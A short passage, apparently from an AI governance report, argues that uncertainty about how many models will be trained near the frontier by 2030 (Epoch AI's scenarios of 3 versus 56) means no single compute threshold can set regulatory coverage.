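The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on the number of models near the frontier. Epoch AI's conservative scenario for 2030 has 3 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run, while its aggressive scenario has 56. To cover at least ten models in the conservative scenario, the threshold would have to be less than 1/2,000 of the largest run. To cover no more than 20 in the aggressive scenario, it would have to be within a factor of about 2.3 of the largest run. No single compute threshold can do both, so a regulator facing that much uncertainty would have to rank models or wait for data on how many developers are training at the frontier.
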